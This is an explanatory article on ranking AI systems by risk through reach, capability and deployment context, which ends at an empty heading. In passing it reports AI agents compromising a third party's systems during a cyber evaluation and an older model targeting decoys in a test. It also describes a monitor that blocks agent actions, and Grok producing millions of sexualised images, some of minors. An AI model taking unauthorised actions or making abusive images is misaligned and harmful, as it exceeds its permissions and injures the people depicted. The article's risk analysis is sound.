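# How to rank AI systems by risk: reach, capability and deployment context

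## What is being ranked, and what risk means

Ranking AI systems by risk means ordering them by how much harm they do or could do, so that people with limited time, money and legal powers can decide where to look first. Regulators use rankings to decide which companies owe extra duties, companies to decide which of their own models need more protection before release, and independent evaluators to choose what to test. Most rankings start from one of three measurements. Reach is the number of people, organisations or connected systems that an AI system touches in a given period. Capability is what a competent user could get a system to do, whether or not anyone has yet. Deployment context covers who has access to a system, which tools and permissions it has, where it runs and which safeguards apply (refusals, misuse filters, monitoring, restricted access). A system can rank high on one of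 these and low on another.

Two announcements on consecutive days in 2026 illustrate the problem of ranking AI systems by risk. On 31 August the European Commission, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, put OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT under the strictest rules in the EU's law on online platforms because its declared number of users in the EU averaged at least 45 million a month. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. This means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had not yet released Astra, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) it declined to give a specific time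 frame.

Which event is better evidence of risk depends on the harm. The European Commission now expects ChatGPT's provider to assess matters such as illegal content, effects on minors, mental well-being and elections, where even a model of ordinary capability can do damage if enough people use it. Breaking into a hardened computer system requires an exceptionally capable model, but perhaps only one user.

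### Models, products, deployments and developers

Anyone ranking AI systems first has to decide what counts as a single entry. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found the basic terms muddled. It proposes defining a model as a set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with an architecture (the structure those numbers fit into), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

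Capability tests usually apply to models, while user counts apply to products. The Commission designated a product. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can also search the web. If OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT, the product's capability may change immediately, but a ranking by users would not reflect this because the user count would at first stay the same.

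Models also change while keeping the same name, so a rank applies to a particular version. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of reasoning models, which developers make by adding large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) to an already trained language model. Thresholds set before this method existed would have missed these models, even though the models were clearly at the frontier. With continual learning, a model's parameters keep changing during use, so even a version number would not reliably identify what was ranked.

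A deployment is one model running in one setup. OpenAI notes that its published capability results for Astra reflect access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, and not the default configuration. Astra therefore has at least two entries in the ranking, because users of one setup can do things that users of the other cannot.

A ranking can also list developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems, should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. On a list of developers, ChatGPT and Astra share one entry, and an unreleased model counts from the day its training begins. But testers cannot use such a list to decide which of a company's systems to examine first, and a small firm with one dangerous specialised model may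 rank low.

The choice between ranking models and ranking whole systems has mattered in legal disputes. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese app whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court found the fault in the components around the model, so a ranking of models alone would have missed it. Italy's data protection authority faced the opposite problem in 2023. It banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind GPT-3.5, the model that then powered it, and lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service, although the data may have remained in the model. The case of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, is weaker evidence. Clearview argued that its algorithm was neutral and separate from its database of faces, and it continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues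 attribute this outcome mainly to differences in privacy law.

For most purposes, the deployment is the most informative thing to rank, because it has users, a model with testable capabilities and a definite set of safeguards. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public), so its developer cannot list its deployments. The ranker then has to rank the model itself and assume that somebody will run it without safeguards.

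### Risk as a sum over harm pathways

In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces a fuller definition to a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, who described risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The scenario matters because "the risk of Astra" is too vague to estimate. A harm pathway is one specified route from an AI system to a harm, with its own likelihood and severity. OpenAI names two pathways to severe cyber harm from Astra. Malicious people could use the model, or the model could take unauthorised actions without a malicious user.

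Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, put numbers on each pathway by multiplying how often the sequence of events starts, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm that results. Adding up the pathways gives the expected harm of a system over a year:

**H = Σ (N × p × S)**

Here N is the number of opportunities for harm in the year, p the chance that one opportunity ends in harm, and S the average size of that harm. For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues split N into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, and p into the chances of completing each step of an attack. Suppose a criminal group has to enter a network, spread through it and lock the files, with an even chance at each step if the earlier ones worked. One attempt in eight succeeds. A model that makes one of those steps certain doubles the rate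 to one in four. Help with steps the group had already mastered would not change the rate, even if it came from a model that scores well on tests.

The measurements a ranker can take relate to different factors. The table adds propensity, meaning what a system tends to do unprompted or under ordinary instructions, rather than what it can do.

| Measurement | Opportunities (N) | Chance of harm (p) | Size of harm (S) |
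|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | More users and more sessions | Little direct effect | Larger where many people depend on one system and it fails for all of them |
| Capability | Draws in less skilled attackers and speeds up each attempt | Higher at steps that used to need rare skill | Larger, for instance through bigger ransoms |
| Propensity | Adds cases that no malicious user started | Higher in ordinary tasks | Depends on what the system does once it goes wrong |
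| Safeguards | Restricted access removes attackers | Refusals and filters block steps | Monitoring can stop an incident early |
| Tools, permissions and location | More tasks run without a person watching | Makes further steps possible | Sets what the system can damage |

Reach mainly affects N. It is a fair proxy for risk when the systems being ranked have similar values of p and S, as rival chatbots that give everyday advice may. When p or S differs between systems by factors of a thousand, user numbers are of very little use for ranking them.

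The right N also depends on the pathway. For cyber attacks, it is the number of attackers with access, not the number of users. For unauthorised actions by a model, it is the number of tasks the model runs, including those inside the company that built it. OpenAI accepts that this pathway applies during internal development. Its agents had already compromised a third party's systems during a cyber evaluation, with no customer involved.

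Capability can raise all three factors, which is the best argument for ranking by it. But Touzet and colleagues insist that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate, since it leaves out who the attackers are, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. It also can't substitute for a measure of propensity. In a simulated test with decoy targets, OpenAI found that its older model GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of runs without production safeguards. Astra, which is much more capable in cybersecurity, never did. This is a company's test of its own product under artificial conditions, but it is enough to show that a more capable model can have a lower propensity.

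Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) build the estimate differently in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that misuse leads to harm. The result is the probability of a scenario and doesn't include the number of attempts. This method suits a catastrophe that could happen at most once, but is rather poorly suited to harm that recurs every day, because systems then differ mostly in the number of attempts. Where there is no historical data, they have assessors choose between bands an order of magnitude wide, which is probably as much precision as anyone can defend.

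The formula needs a common unit, so someone must decide what deaths, dollars and violations of rights are each worth before they can be added together. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers diffuse effects such as disruption of the labour market, and they concede that data on harms directly linked to AI are scarce. To check their estimates, they falsified three of twelve probabilities before showing them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring about the expert's judgment, but only one person was tested, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing that the other nine probabilities are right.

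Anyone ranking systems by risk must also say what each estimate is measured against. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes inherent risk, which exists before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains after them. A very capable model with strong safeguards can rank first by inherent risk but only in the middle by residual risk. Marginal risk is the difference in risk from some baseline. It is similar to uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they already had. Developers choose different baselines, and some compare a new model with competitors' models already on the market. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed, because each release seems to add little risk compared with the last.

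### Expected harm, worst cases and harm on record

Two pathways can have the same expected harm but differ greatly in how often harm occurs and how severe it is. In an invented example, a popular assistant gets 100 million risky questions a year, one answer in a million causes harm, and each harm costs $10,000. That makes 100 incidents and $1 million a year. A restricted model enables ten attempts at a disaster each year, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and each success costs $1 billion. The expected harm is again $1 million a year, but it comes from a catastrophe that happens once every 1,000 years on average.

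Ranking by expected harm treats the two as equal. It counts small, frequent harms in full and gives no extra weight to a harm for being frightening. Its weakness is that p may be unknown. If the chance of success could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the restricted model's expected harm could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million, and its rank is a guess. Ranking by worst case avoids the guess by ignoring p, but then every system that could conceivably contribute to a disaster ties for first place.

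Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations each combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one per billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Both rules specify a severity and then cap its frequency. AI developers cannot yet offer guarantees of this kind, because nobody designs a model's inner workings part by part as engineers design a reactor. Anyone ranking AI systems therefore has to rely on capability tests and judgement about safeguards for the most severe pathways to harm.

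Recorded harm also differs from possible harm. Murray and colleagues consider AI-specific incident reports too scarce for robust statistics and not always informative about newer models. The reports are probably skewed towards systems with high visibility, meaning public attention through press coverage, downloads, searches and the reports themselves. User figures are also incomplete because observed reach includes only what a provider reports or an outsider can see. Ranking by past incidents gives every unreleased model a score of zero, but relying only on imagined scenarios can overlook people whom a widely used product is already harming.

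### Orderings, tiers and the purpose of a ranking

A ranking shows only that one system is riskier than another, so even the top-ranked system may be harmless. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) describe tiers as categories of expected harm, with responses that the risk manager fixes in advance. A threshold is the line between two tiers. In their illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. They would add a safety margin near each threshold, wider at the higher tiers, so that measurement error does not place a dangerous system in too low a tier.

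The Commission and OpenAI both applied thresholds that do not measure expected harm. The Commission's threshold is a number of users, and OpenAI's Critical level describes a capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework 9% for its risk-modelling methodology and finds minimal detail on how the company determines the probability and severity of harm.

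Whether that is a fault depends on what the threshold is for. A law needs a threshold that companies can check in advance and cannot easily avoid. A user count meets those needs fairly well, though it measures danger only crudely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends fitting the measure to the aim, using test results where the concern is misuse of a particular capability and the number of commercial users where it is broad dependence on one model.

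Someone with ten testers and fifty systems has to decide which to test first, and risk may not be the only criterion. Murray and colleagues would direct evaluations to the largest sources of uncertainty, where a result would change the risk estimate most. A model that everyone agrees is dangerous may deserve strict controls but little further testing, while an obscure model that nobody has examined deserves a first look.

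To decide whether to release a system, the developer has to judge whether the residual risk of that deployment, including the worst cases, falls below a limit it set beforehand. This requires no comparison with other systems, because a model could be less dangerous than a rival's and still exceed the limit. OpenAI, for example, concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm and planned to release it, with its most advanced cyber capabilities available at first only to a group of testers.

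## Measuring reach, and the harms that grow with it

Companies that run AI services already keep records of who uses them, which makes reach seem the easiest of these measurements to take, but turning those records into one number per model is harder. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed procedure in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and it lets the Commission consider a model's reach when deciding which models those are.

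### Counting the users of a model

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot and a developer whose program sends the model requests. They count a person as a user only if that person sends more than N requests within a period T. They suggest one month for T and leave N open, but say it should be above one, to exclude single visits, and low enough to include casual users.

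The choice of N can greatly change a system's measured reach. Suppose 10 million people try a chatbot in a month, 4 million of them send only one or two requests, and 1 million send more than 50. With N set at 2, the chatbot's reach is 6 million, and with N set at 50, it is 1 million. A low N suits harms that a single bad answer can cause, while a high N suits slow effects on people's beliefs. Röttger and colleagues worry most about these slow effects, so their preference for a low N fits their argument rather poorly.

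When people use a model through a website or app with accounts, the provider counts registered users. If no account is needed, it counts IP addresses (the network addresses that requests come from), which is less accurate because one person may use several. Software usually connects to a model through an application programming interface (API), where the provider counts account holders. Röttger and colleagues prefer this to counting API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, because one customer can create many keys and a key is not specific to one model. They also prefer it to counting requests, because one customer can send a great many.

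Each month, every provider above a minimum size would send the regulator a file with one line per model and a column for each of the three counts. A provider here is anyone who makes a model available to users, including a cloud company that resells access and an employer that runs a model for its staff. The regulator would then add up the figures for each model:

**Reach of a model = Σ (registered users + unregistered addresses + API users)**

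The sum covers all providers of that model. Röttger and colleagues guess that a minimum size in the thousands of users would include hundreds of providers, and that reach should start to matter for systemic risk only when a model has millions of users. They admit that nobody can set either figure well yet, because so little usage data is public. They propose that providers report for several months before the regulator sets the thresholds.

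### What the count leaves out

The API column is the weakest of the three. Suppose a model has 3 million users in its developer's own chat app and 2,000 API customers, one of which runs a homework app with 900,000 users. The API column counts the whole homework app as one user. Röttger and colleagues deal with this by requiring the homework company to report its own users, which brings the total to 3,902,000.

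But if 300,000 of the pupils also use the chat app, the real number of people is about 3.6 million, and the total is 8% too high. According to the study, double counting of this kind should be negligible. That is probably right for deciding whether a model has passed a threshold in the millions, but it is a less safe assumption for comparing a model offered by dozens of apps with one offered by a single app.

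Small providers leave the opposite gap. If the minimum for reporting were 5,000 users, a model could reach a million people through 500 apps with 2,000 users each. None of the apps would report its users, and the API column would show only 500.

Röttger and colleagues also deliberately exclude anyone who encounters a model's output without using the model, for instance by reading an article it wrote, seeing its pictures in an advertisement or having a spam filter sort their mail. Including these people would put nearly every internet user within reach of every major model, making the number useless for comparison. The count also excludes individuals who run a model privately on their own computers, on the grounds that there are too few to affect a count in the millions and that nobody could make them report.

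The study also doesn't cover critical settings such as hospitals, infrastructure and the financial system. A model that helps run a power grid might have 200 direct users and several million people who depend on it, but the procedure would count only the 200. The procedure doesn't account for what people use a model for, so ten million people asking for recipes count the same as ten million asking which medicines they can safely combine.

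### Downloads, searches and surveys

Outsiders cannot see providers' records, so they often use public signs of popularity instead. These include downloads and likes on Hugging Face (a site that hosts open-weight models), stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, Google searches, social media posts, academic citations and press coverage. Röttger and colleagues reject all of them as measures of reach, because none of them can show how many people used a particular model in a given month, or how many of those people were in the EU.

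Counts of downloads, posts and forum threads measure a model's visibility rather than its use. One download may serve a million customers of a company, or may sit unused on a student's laptop. Total downloads also never fall, even after everyone has moved on to a newer model, and a closed model has no downloads at all. A company or its fans can also produce posts and forum threads in bulk.

The case against using these proxies to set a legal threshold is strong, but rejecting them outright seems too strict when the aim is to decide where to look first. Although a sudden jump in downloads of an obscure open-weight model is poor evidence of how many people use it, it is a good reason for an evaluator to test the model for an afternoon.

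The study's main objection to surveys is that people know they use ChatGPT but rarely know which model, let alone which version, is answering them. The AI Act regulates models, so a survey would count users of products instead of users of models. A regulator would also have to survey large samples across the member states every month or so, which would be expensive. The first objection matters much less when ranking products, and Röttger and colleagues accept that surveys might give reasonable estimates for those.

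The remaining source is reports from providers, and the study does not address whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand them. Unless providers have to report, data on observed reach is largely limited to what they choose to publish.

### Agents

Counting people works best when a person types each request, and badly for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little or no human input. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Those agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or about 45 an hour for each agent running.

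The procedure for counting reach would record almost none of this. It would count only the employees who started the agents, and for EU purposes only those in the EU. If their number fell below the reporting minimum, the figure would be zero.

The 30,000 figure also isn't comparable to a monthly user count. It is the number of agents running at a given moment, whereas monthly users include everyone who appeared at least once in the month. A website with 30,000 visitors at any moment may have millions in a month. Agent-hours would be a better unit. Thirty thousand agents running continuously through August come to about 22 million agent-hours.

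For the harm pathway in which a model takes unauthorised actions, the number of opportunities, N, is the amount of this kind of activity. Anthropic's figures also give a rough early indication of how often something looks wrong. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automatic monitor checks every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in the month. A separate system checks the records afterwards, flagging around 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passing about 50 of them to people. Blocked decisions are not harms, because the monitor stopped them and many may have been harmless anyway. The figures also don't include bad decisions that the monitors missed. They are still far more relevant to this pathway than the number of people with a login.

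Agent activity can also grow while the number of users stays the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. Typical sessions may have changed less.

Heavy use of an AI system inside one company can affect people who never use it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that AI was speeding up the research but that it was hard to say by how much. If he is right, a few thousand people using a model at one company could affect how soon everyone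 else faces more dangerous models.

There is no common definition of an agent or a decision, so comparing one company's totals with another's would be guesswork. The trend in a single company's totals is more informative.

### How small biases could add up

Reach matters despite these gaps. Röttger and colleagues argue that some risks exist only because a model is widely used. Chat assistants influence what information their users see and how it is framed. A biased assistant may therefore shift each user's beliefs slightly, and if millions of people use it, those small shifts could change what a society believes.

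The harms that grow with a model's reach can be fairly ordinary. A model might argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, fall back on gender stereotypes when it writes stories, treat American customs as the norm, or give misleading answers about climate change. Any reasonably capable language model can have biases like these, even if it isn't a frontier model.

One model's bias pushes all its users in the same direction, which is the best reason to take the argument seriously. Human advisers are biased in different ways, so much of their bias cancels out. If 10,000 advisers lean at random, their average lean is about a hundredth of a typical adviser's, because the average of n independent errors shrinks with the square root of n. If one model replaces all 10,000, its bias doesn't cancel out. So concentration matters as well as size. Ten models with different biases and ten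 million users each should distort public opinion less than one model with a hundred million users.

The weakest step is the claim about individuals. People argue with chatbots, forget what they read, hear other views and may choose an assistant that already agrees with them. Röttger and colleagues do not measure how much a biased model changes its users' beliefs or how long the change lasts. They infer from how widely people already use these models that risks from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now". The effect is unlikely to be exactly zero, but ranking systems by risk requires an estimate of its size, which depends on the strength of the bias as much as on the number of users. A model with 5 million users and a strong bias may do more damage than one with 50 million users and a weak bias.

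Röttger and colleagues contrast this with the risks of frontier capability, where experts disagree about both the probability and the severity of harm. Harm from reach comes mostly from ordinary use, so an evaluator would check many everyday conversations for slanted answers instead of trying to get the model to help with a weapon. The researchers concede that adding reach as a criterion would burden more companies, require regulators to have expertise in both kinds of risk, and perhaps draw attention away from what some people see as the most critical risks.

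### Users in distress

The number of people exposed to mental health risks from chatbots is roughly known. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

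These are tiny percentages of an enormous number. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied them to roughly 800 million weekly users:

- 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people with indicators of suicidal planning or intent
- 800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania

A chatbot with the same rates and 8 million weekly users would have 12,000 people in one group and 5,600 in the other. Adding the two groups would double-count the people who show both kinds of sign, and multiplying a weekly figure by 52 could count the same person many times.

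The estimates are also less reliable than they look because, as OpenAI warns, detecting something so rare means accepting some false alarms. Suppose that 800,000 users, or 0.1%, are at risk and the detector finds 80% of them, or 640,000 people. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, or about 560,000 people, it would report 1.2 million people, the same as the headline number, and nearly half of them would not be at risk. OpenAI did not publish the detector's error rates in the post, so outsiders cannot correct the estimates.

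More importantly, this figure counts people who were in distress while using ChatGPT, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Distress exists in any population, as OpenAI points out, and some of these users may have got help they would not otherwise have looked for. Estimating harm would require knowing how often the model answers badly and how often a bad answer makes things worse.

OpenAI published some evidence on the first of these. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated graders found that the updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million people to estimate the number of bad answers a week, because OpenAI deliberately picked conversations likely to go badly and says the error rates do not represent normal traffic. In normal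 traffic, it estimates that bad responses on this subject fell by 65%, but it does not give the starting rate. Clinicians who graded responses for the company agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so what counts as a bad answer is also somewhat uncertain.

The figures justify putting ChatGPT near the top of a list of products to examine for this harm, because it has so many vulnerable users that a small change in the model's behaviour affects a lot of people. If 2% (an invented figure) of the 1.2 million had been getting a harmful answer each week, reducing those answers by 65% would spare 15,600 people a week. The same improvement in the chatbot with 8 million users would spare 156.

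### Sexualised images made with Grok

The harm is easier to see in the case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Grok has a public account on X, and in late 2025 users could ask it to alter a photograph of a real person and post the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women and children. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in the nine days up to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts.

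The New York Times (Conger and colleagues) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, separately estimated how many of the images were sexual.

| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1–7 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
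| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

Both relied on AI models to classify the pictures, and the newspaper's reporters also checked a selection by hand. CCDH's total is easy to reproduce from the figures in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and applied that proportion to the full set of about 4.6 million. Even the lower estimate, 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, averages more than 8,000 an hour.

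CCDH did not establish how many of these images were non-consensual. It counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and it did not look at the users' requests. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the estimate therefore includes both altered photographs of real people and figures that Grok invented from a text description. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) still describes all 3 million as non-consensual. There is separate evidence that many were. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors. That sample is too small, and too different from CCDH's, to justify estimating that three-quarters of the 3 million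 images were non-consensual.

The figure for children is also an estimate. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Because the count is so small, chance variation alone means the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which presents a central estimate as a minimum.

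Despite these reservations, the case is strong evidence for taking reach seriously. Software for undressing people in photographs already existed. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies people on the forum 4chan who make such images for one another on request, and discusses the spread of image and video generators such as Stable Diffusion and Wan. Conger and colleagues report that experts on online harassment thought Grok stood out for the scale and public nature of the images. For comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Someone ranking systems by capability would have had no particular reason to single out Grok's picture editing.

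A ranking by monthly users would not have given much warning either. The number of people on X cannot have risen fourteenfold over the new year. More of them asked for these images, and a monthly report would have arrived after the worst was over. On 8 January X limited image creation by the account to paying users, which cut the number of images significantly. The following week it said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing. These safeguards did not at first cover Grok's own app and website. Reuters also found that Grok kept making sexualised images after users said the person in them did not consent, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

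The Grok case also doesn't fit well with how Röttger and colleagues divide up the problem. They link risks from reach to ordinary, well-meaning use, and malicious use mainly to advanced capabilities. But large numbers of people deliberately used Grok for abuse that required neither rare skill nor a frontier model. Under the study's definition, reach includes the person who typed the request, while the woman in the picture and everyone who saw it fall under indirect exposure. For image abuse, the number of people depicted would be a much better measure than the number of users.

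Nobody has that number. Outsiders could count the images only because Grok posted them publicly, and Conger and colleagues still depended on an analytics company that collects posts from X. Both estimates leave out images that people made privately in the Grok app, so the 3 million are only part of the total. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual images on the platform. *From Celebrities to Anyone* argues that earlier research overlooked victims who are not famous, because they are scattered, their images do not spread far and the public pays little attention.

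Official findings have been slow. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had finished gathering evidence on X by October 2026 but had not yet decided whether the company had broken the law (Ofcom, 2026).

### Can reach alone cause a catastrophe?

Röttger and colleagues write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", and conclude that risks from reach are probably less severe than risks from capability. They offer no estimate to support this conclusion. It is believable for the harm they have in mind, a slight political or cultural bias, because such a bias works slowly and people have time to notice it and correct the model.

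It is less convincing for sudden faults. Suppose a company releases a faulty update that seriously harms one user in 10,000. The update would harm 10,000 people at once if the assistant had 100 million users, but only ten if it had 100,000.

An update can greatly change a model's behaviour. On OpenAI's test of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92% between two versions of GPT-5. A change for the worse would reach the same users just as quickly. The company could withdraw a bad update once it noticed the problem, which would limit the damage from slow harms more than from quick ones.

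Harm can also build up without a single catastrophe. Suppose that each week, one in 100,000 of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users with indicators of suicidal planning died because of an answer that a better model would not have given. Nobody has measured this rate, and the true one could be far lower or higher. At the assumed rate, 12 people would die each week and more than 600 each year, as many as in several airliner crashes, but the deaths might be too spread out for anyone to notice a pattern.

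In both examples, a faulty update or a bad answer does the damage, rather than reach itself. But defending the study's claim on that basis makes it almost empty, since reach only ever harms people by multiplying some fault or misuse. The claim is not a good reason to assume that widely used systems have a low worst case. This matters more because the study excludes hospitals, infrastructure and finance, where a fault in one widely used model could hurt people who had never used it.

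## Estimating capability from training compute and benchmarks

User counts come from company records, but there is no comparable record of everything a model could do. Regulators therefore first estimated capability from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Researchers have since proposed combining scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one number for general capability.

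### Why training compute came first

A developer can calculate training compute before training begins:

**Training compute = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds**

For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Outsiders can roughly estimate this total from a company's chip purchases or its data centre's power supply. For a language model, they can also multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

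Capability tests need a finished model, so they come too late for a rule that applies during training. This is one reason the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute passes a fixed amount.

More compute tends to produce better models, other things being equal. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tested this on eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months in 2024, so its methods probably changed little between them. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with ten times the compute of GPT-4, improved on it by at least as much as the trend across the Llama models predicted.

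### Where compute gives the wrong order

GPT-5 is the clearest case of training compute failing as a measure of capability. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. But *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, concludes that GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI cannot give exact figures. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, so a ranking by compute would probably have put the two in the wrong order.

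The way OpenAI divided its compute explains this. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, the developer improves the model's behaviour and problem-solving, often by rewarding good answers. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then new post-training methods produced reasoning models. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer using the old methods spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pre-training to reach the same performance. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, so a compute threshold that suited the old methods would be about nine times too high for the new ones. The real saving varies by benchmark, and Epoch AI had little data with which to estimate it.

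These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more total compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Someone ranking developers might prefer this total, but it is harder to assign to a particular model.

GPT-5 fits a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. This is a guess about OpenAI's view, but it is consistent with the pattern.

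Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a personal computer match the abilities of frontier models in under a year. A fixed compute threshold would flag a large model from last year but miss a small one that can now do the same things, even though anyone can run the small one without supervision.

Distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, makes the smaller model's training compute ambiguous. Suppose training the larger model took 10²⁶ FLOP and training the smaller one took 10²⁴. Including the larger model's compute raises the smaller model's total from 10²⁴ to 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 100 times as much.

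Users can also get more capability from a model by having it attempt a problem many times, which adds nothing to its training compute. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, 20 independent attempts will include at least one success 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). This only helps someone who can recognise the successful attempt, but an attacker trying to break into a computer usually can.

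Training compute can also understate the risk from specialist models. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at the game but could do nothing else. An equally narrow system trained to find software flaws could be dangerous with far less compute than a general chatbot.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, because the easy gains from post-training would run out. If so, training compute may again become a better guide to the capability of the most advanced general models. Estimates for small, distilled or specialist models would still have the same errors. A very large training run is a good reason to examine a model early, but a small one is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

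### Combining benchmark scores

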